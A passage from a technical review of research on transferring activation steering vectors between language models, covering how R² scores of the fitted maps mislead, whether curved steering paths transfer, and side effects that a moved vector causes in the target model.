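| Regression, fitted on the same test | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Regression, fitted on the other test | −1.73 | −3.83 |
| Rotation, fitted on the same test | −0.56 | −1.29 |
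| Regression, fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.27 | −0.22 |

Maps fitted on the other test did much worse than predicting the average activation for all 20 pairs. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular sets of directions, and that a map has to be fitted on the kind of reasoning it will be used for.

The scores don't establish that much, because a wrong average can also make *R*² very negative. Suppose a map predicts every difference between maths problems perfectly, but all its predictions are off by the same fixed vector *c*. If *V* is the average squared distance of the activations from their own average, then

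*R*² = 1 − ‖*c*‖² / *V*

If the fixed shift *c* is twice as long as the typical distance from the average, *R*² is −3, but the map would still move steering vectors perfectly because the transfer rule doesn't include the shift. Trivia questions and maths problems probably have quite different average activations, so such a shift could explain part of the collapse. Fitting on only 200 questions, when each activation has thousands of entries, would also make a map unreliable on new kinds of text. Testing whether a map fitted on one domain can still steer in the other would be more informative than *R*².

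A map doesn't always have to be fitted on text about the concept. Truthfulness and sentiment vectors kept at least 44 per cent of their effect when Sadeghi and Becker moved them with maps fitted on neutral text. But Lee and Kondor's safety probes failed with a map fitted only on film reviews, so it is probably safest to fit the map on a large, varied collection of text that includes the kind the vector will be used on.

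The rotation scores do not necessarily contradict Murphy and Brostow's finding that rotations moved steering directions 92 per cent as well as a free linear map. *R*² penalises rotations because they cannot shrink their predictions. If two models vary equally along matching directions, with a correlation of *r*, a rotation scores 2*r* − 1, while a map that can also shrink its predictions scores *r*². At *r* = 0.4 the scores are −0.2 and 0.16, even though both maps point a steering vector the same way. Murphy and Brostow measured how the vectors changed the target model's outputs, which is better evidence about steering than *R*².

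### Following a curve in another model

Within Llama 3.1 8B, steering along a curve changed the answers more smoothly than steering in a straight line, so a curved path might also transfer better between models. The experiments so far don't settle this, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted and used each curve in the same model, and Sadeghi and Becker moved only single directions between models.

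An affine map turns each point *s*(*u*) on the source's curve into *Ms*(*u*) + *b* in the target. The map keeps straight lines straight, so a straight path that cuts across the curve in the source also cuts across the converted curve in the target. If the map is accurate and the target arranges the concept in a matching way, the curved path should keep its advantage over the straight one.

Errors in the map could cancel that advantage. On a circle of radius 1, a straight path between two points separated by an angle θ leaves the circle by at most

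1 − cos(θ/2)

For seven evenly spaced weekdays, this is 0.10 from Tuesday to Wednesday and 0.78 from Tuesday to Friday. A map with an *R*² of 0.6 has a typical error of about 0.63 on the same scale. If the weekday averages had errors that large, following the curve would make little difference between adjacent days, though it might still help from Tuesday to Friday. Averaging over many prompts should reduce the errors, as long as they don't all point the same way.

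A curved path has no advantage over a straight one if a concept has only two values and the aim is to move all the way from one to the other, because both paths end at the same activation. Researchers usually treat refusal, for example, as something a model either does or doesn't do. Curves are more relevant to concepts with degrees, such as how confident a model is.

An engineer could also fit a new curve in the target model and take only the order of the values from the source. This relies on claim 2, that the same shapes recur, but it doesn't require matching coordinates or distances. Transfer would add little for ages or weekdays, since anyone can write new prompts with known answers. It would be more useful for a concept that is hard to label, such as degrees of deceptiveness, but somebody would first have to show that the concept forms a curve.

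One could test this directly by fitting a curve for ages in one model and moving it to a model from another family. With side effects held equal, the moved curve should steer better than a moved straight vector and nearly as well as a curve fitted in the target model.

### Side effects in the target

The right strength for a steering vector can differ greatly between models, so an engineer has to choose it again for each target model. Sadeghi and Becker set the strength relative to the length of the activation, which should correct for differences in scale. But a strength of a tenth of that length, which worked well in Llama and Qwen, had a side effect about 100 times too large in Gemma. In the experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, Phi-3-mini did best on TruthfulQA when the converted activation made up a quarter of the mixture. On GSM8K, no target model corrected any answers once the converted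 activation's share reached 80 per cent, because stronger interventions disrupted the text.

A moved vector can also change answers it wasn't meant to change. Murphy and Brostow rotated directions for words from language models into Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. To make it report an elephant instead of a dog, they added the direction for "elephant" minus the direction for "dog". Across many such pairs of objects, the model named the new object in 87 per cent of photos of the old one. But it named the new object in 38 per cent of unrelated photos and in 26 per cent of plain grey images too.

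Safety tests on the source model may not predict such side effects. Murphy and Brostow steered different language models towards the same word, each with its own vector, and compared the side effects on other words. The correlation between models was only about 0.45 for directions that promote words, and 0.62 to 0.68 for vectors made from activations. A moved vector's side effects correlated more closely with those of the target model's own vector, at 0.72 to 0.78. So the side effects depend largely on the target model, and engineers have to test for them in that model.

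If a moved vector does nothing, an engineer can see this by reading a few replies. Side effects are easier to miss because they may appear only on some kinds of prompt. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" with their own vectors, the models also began to say "I don't know" to 1 to 7 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The vectors had stayed within the limit on neutral sentences, so checking those sentences alone wouldn't have revealed this.
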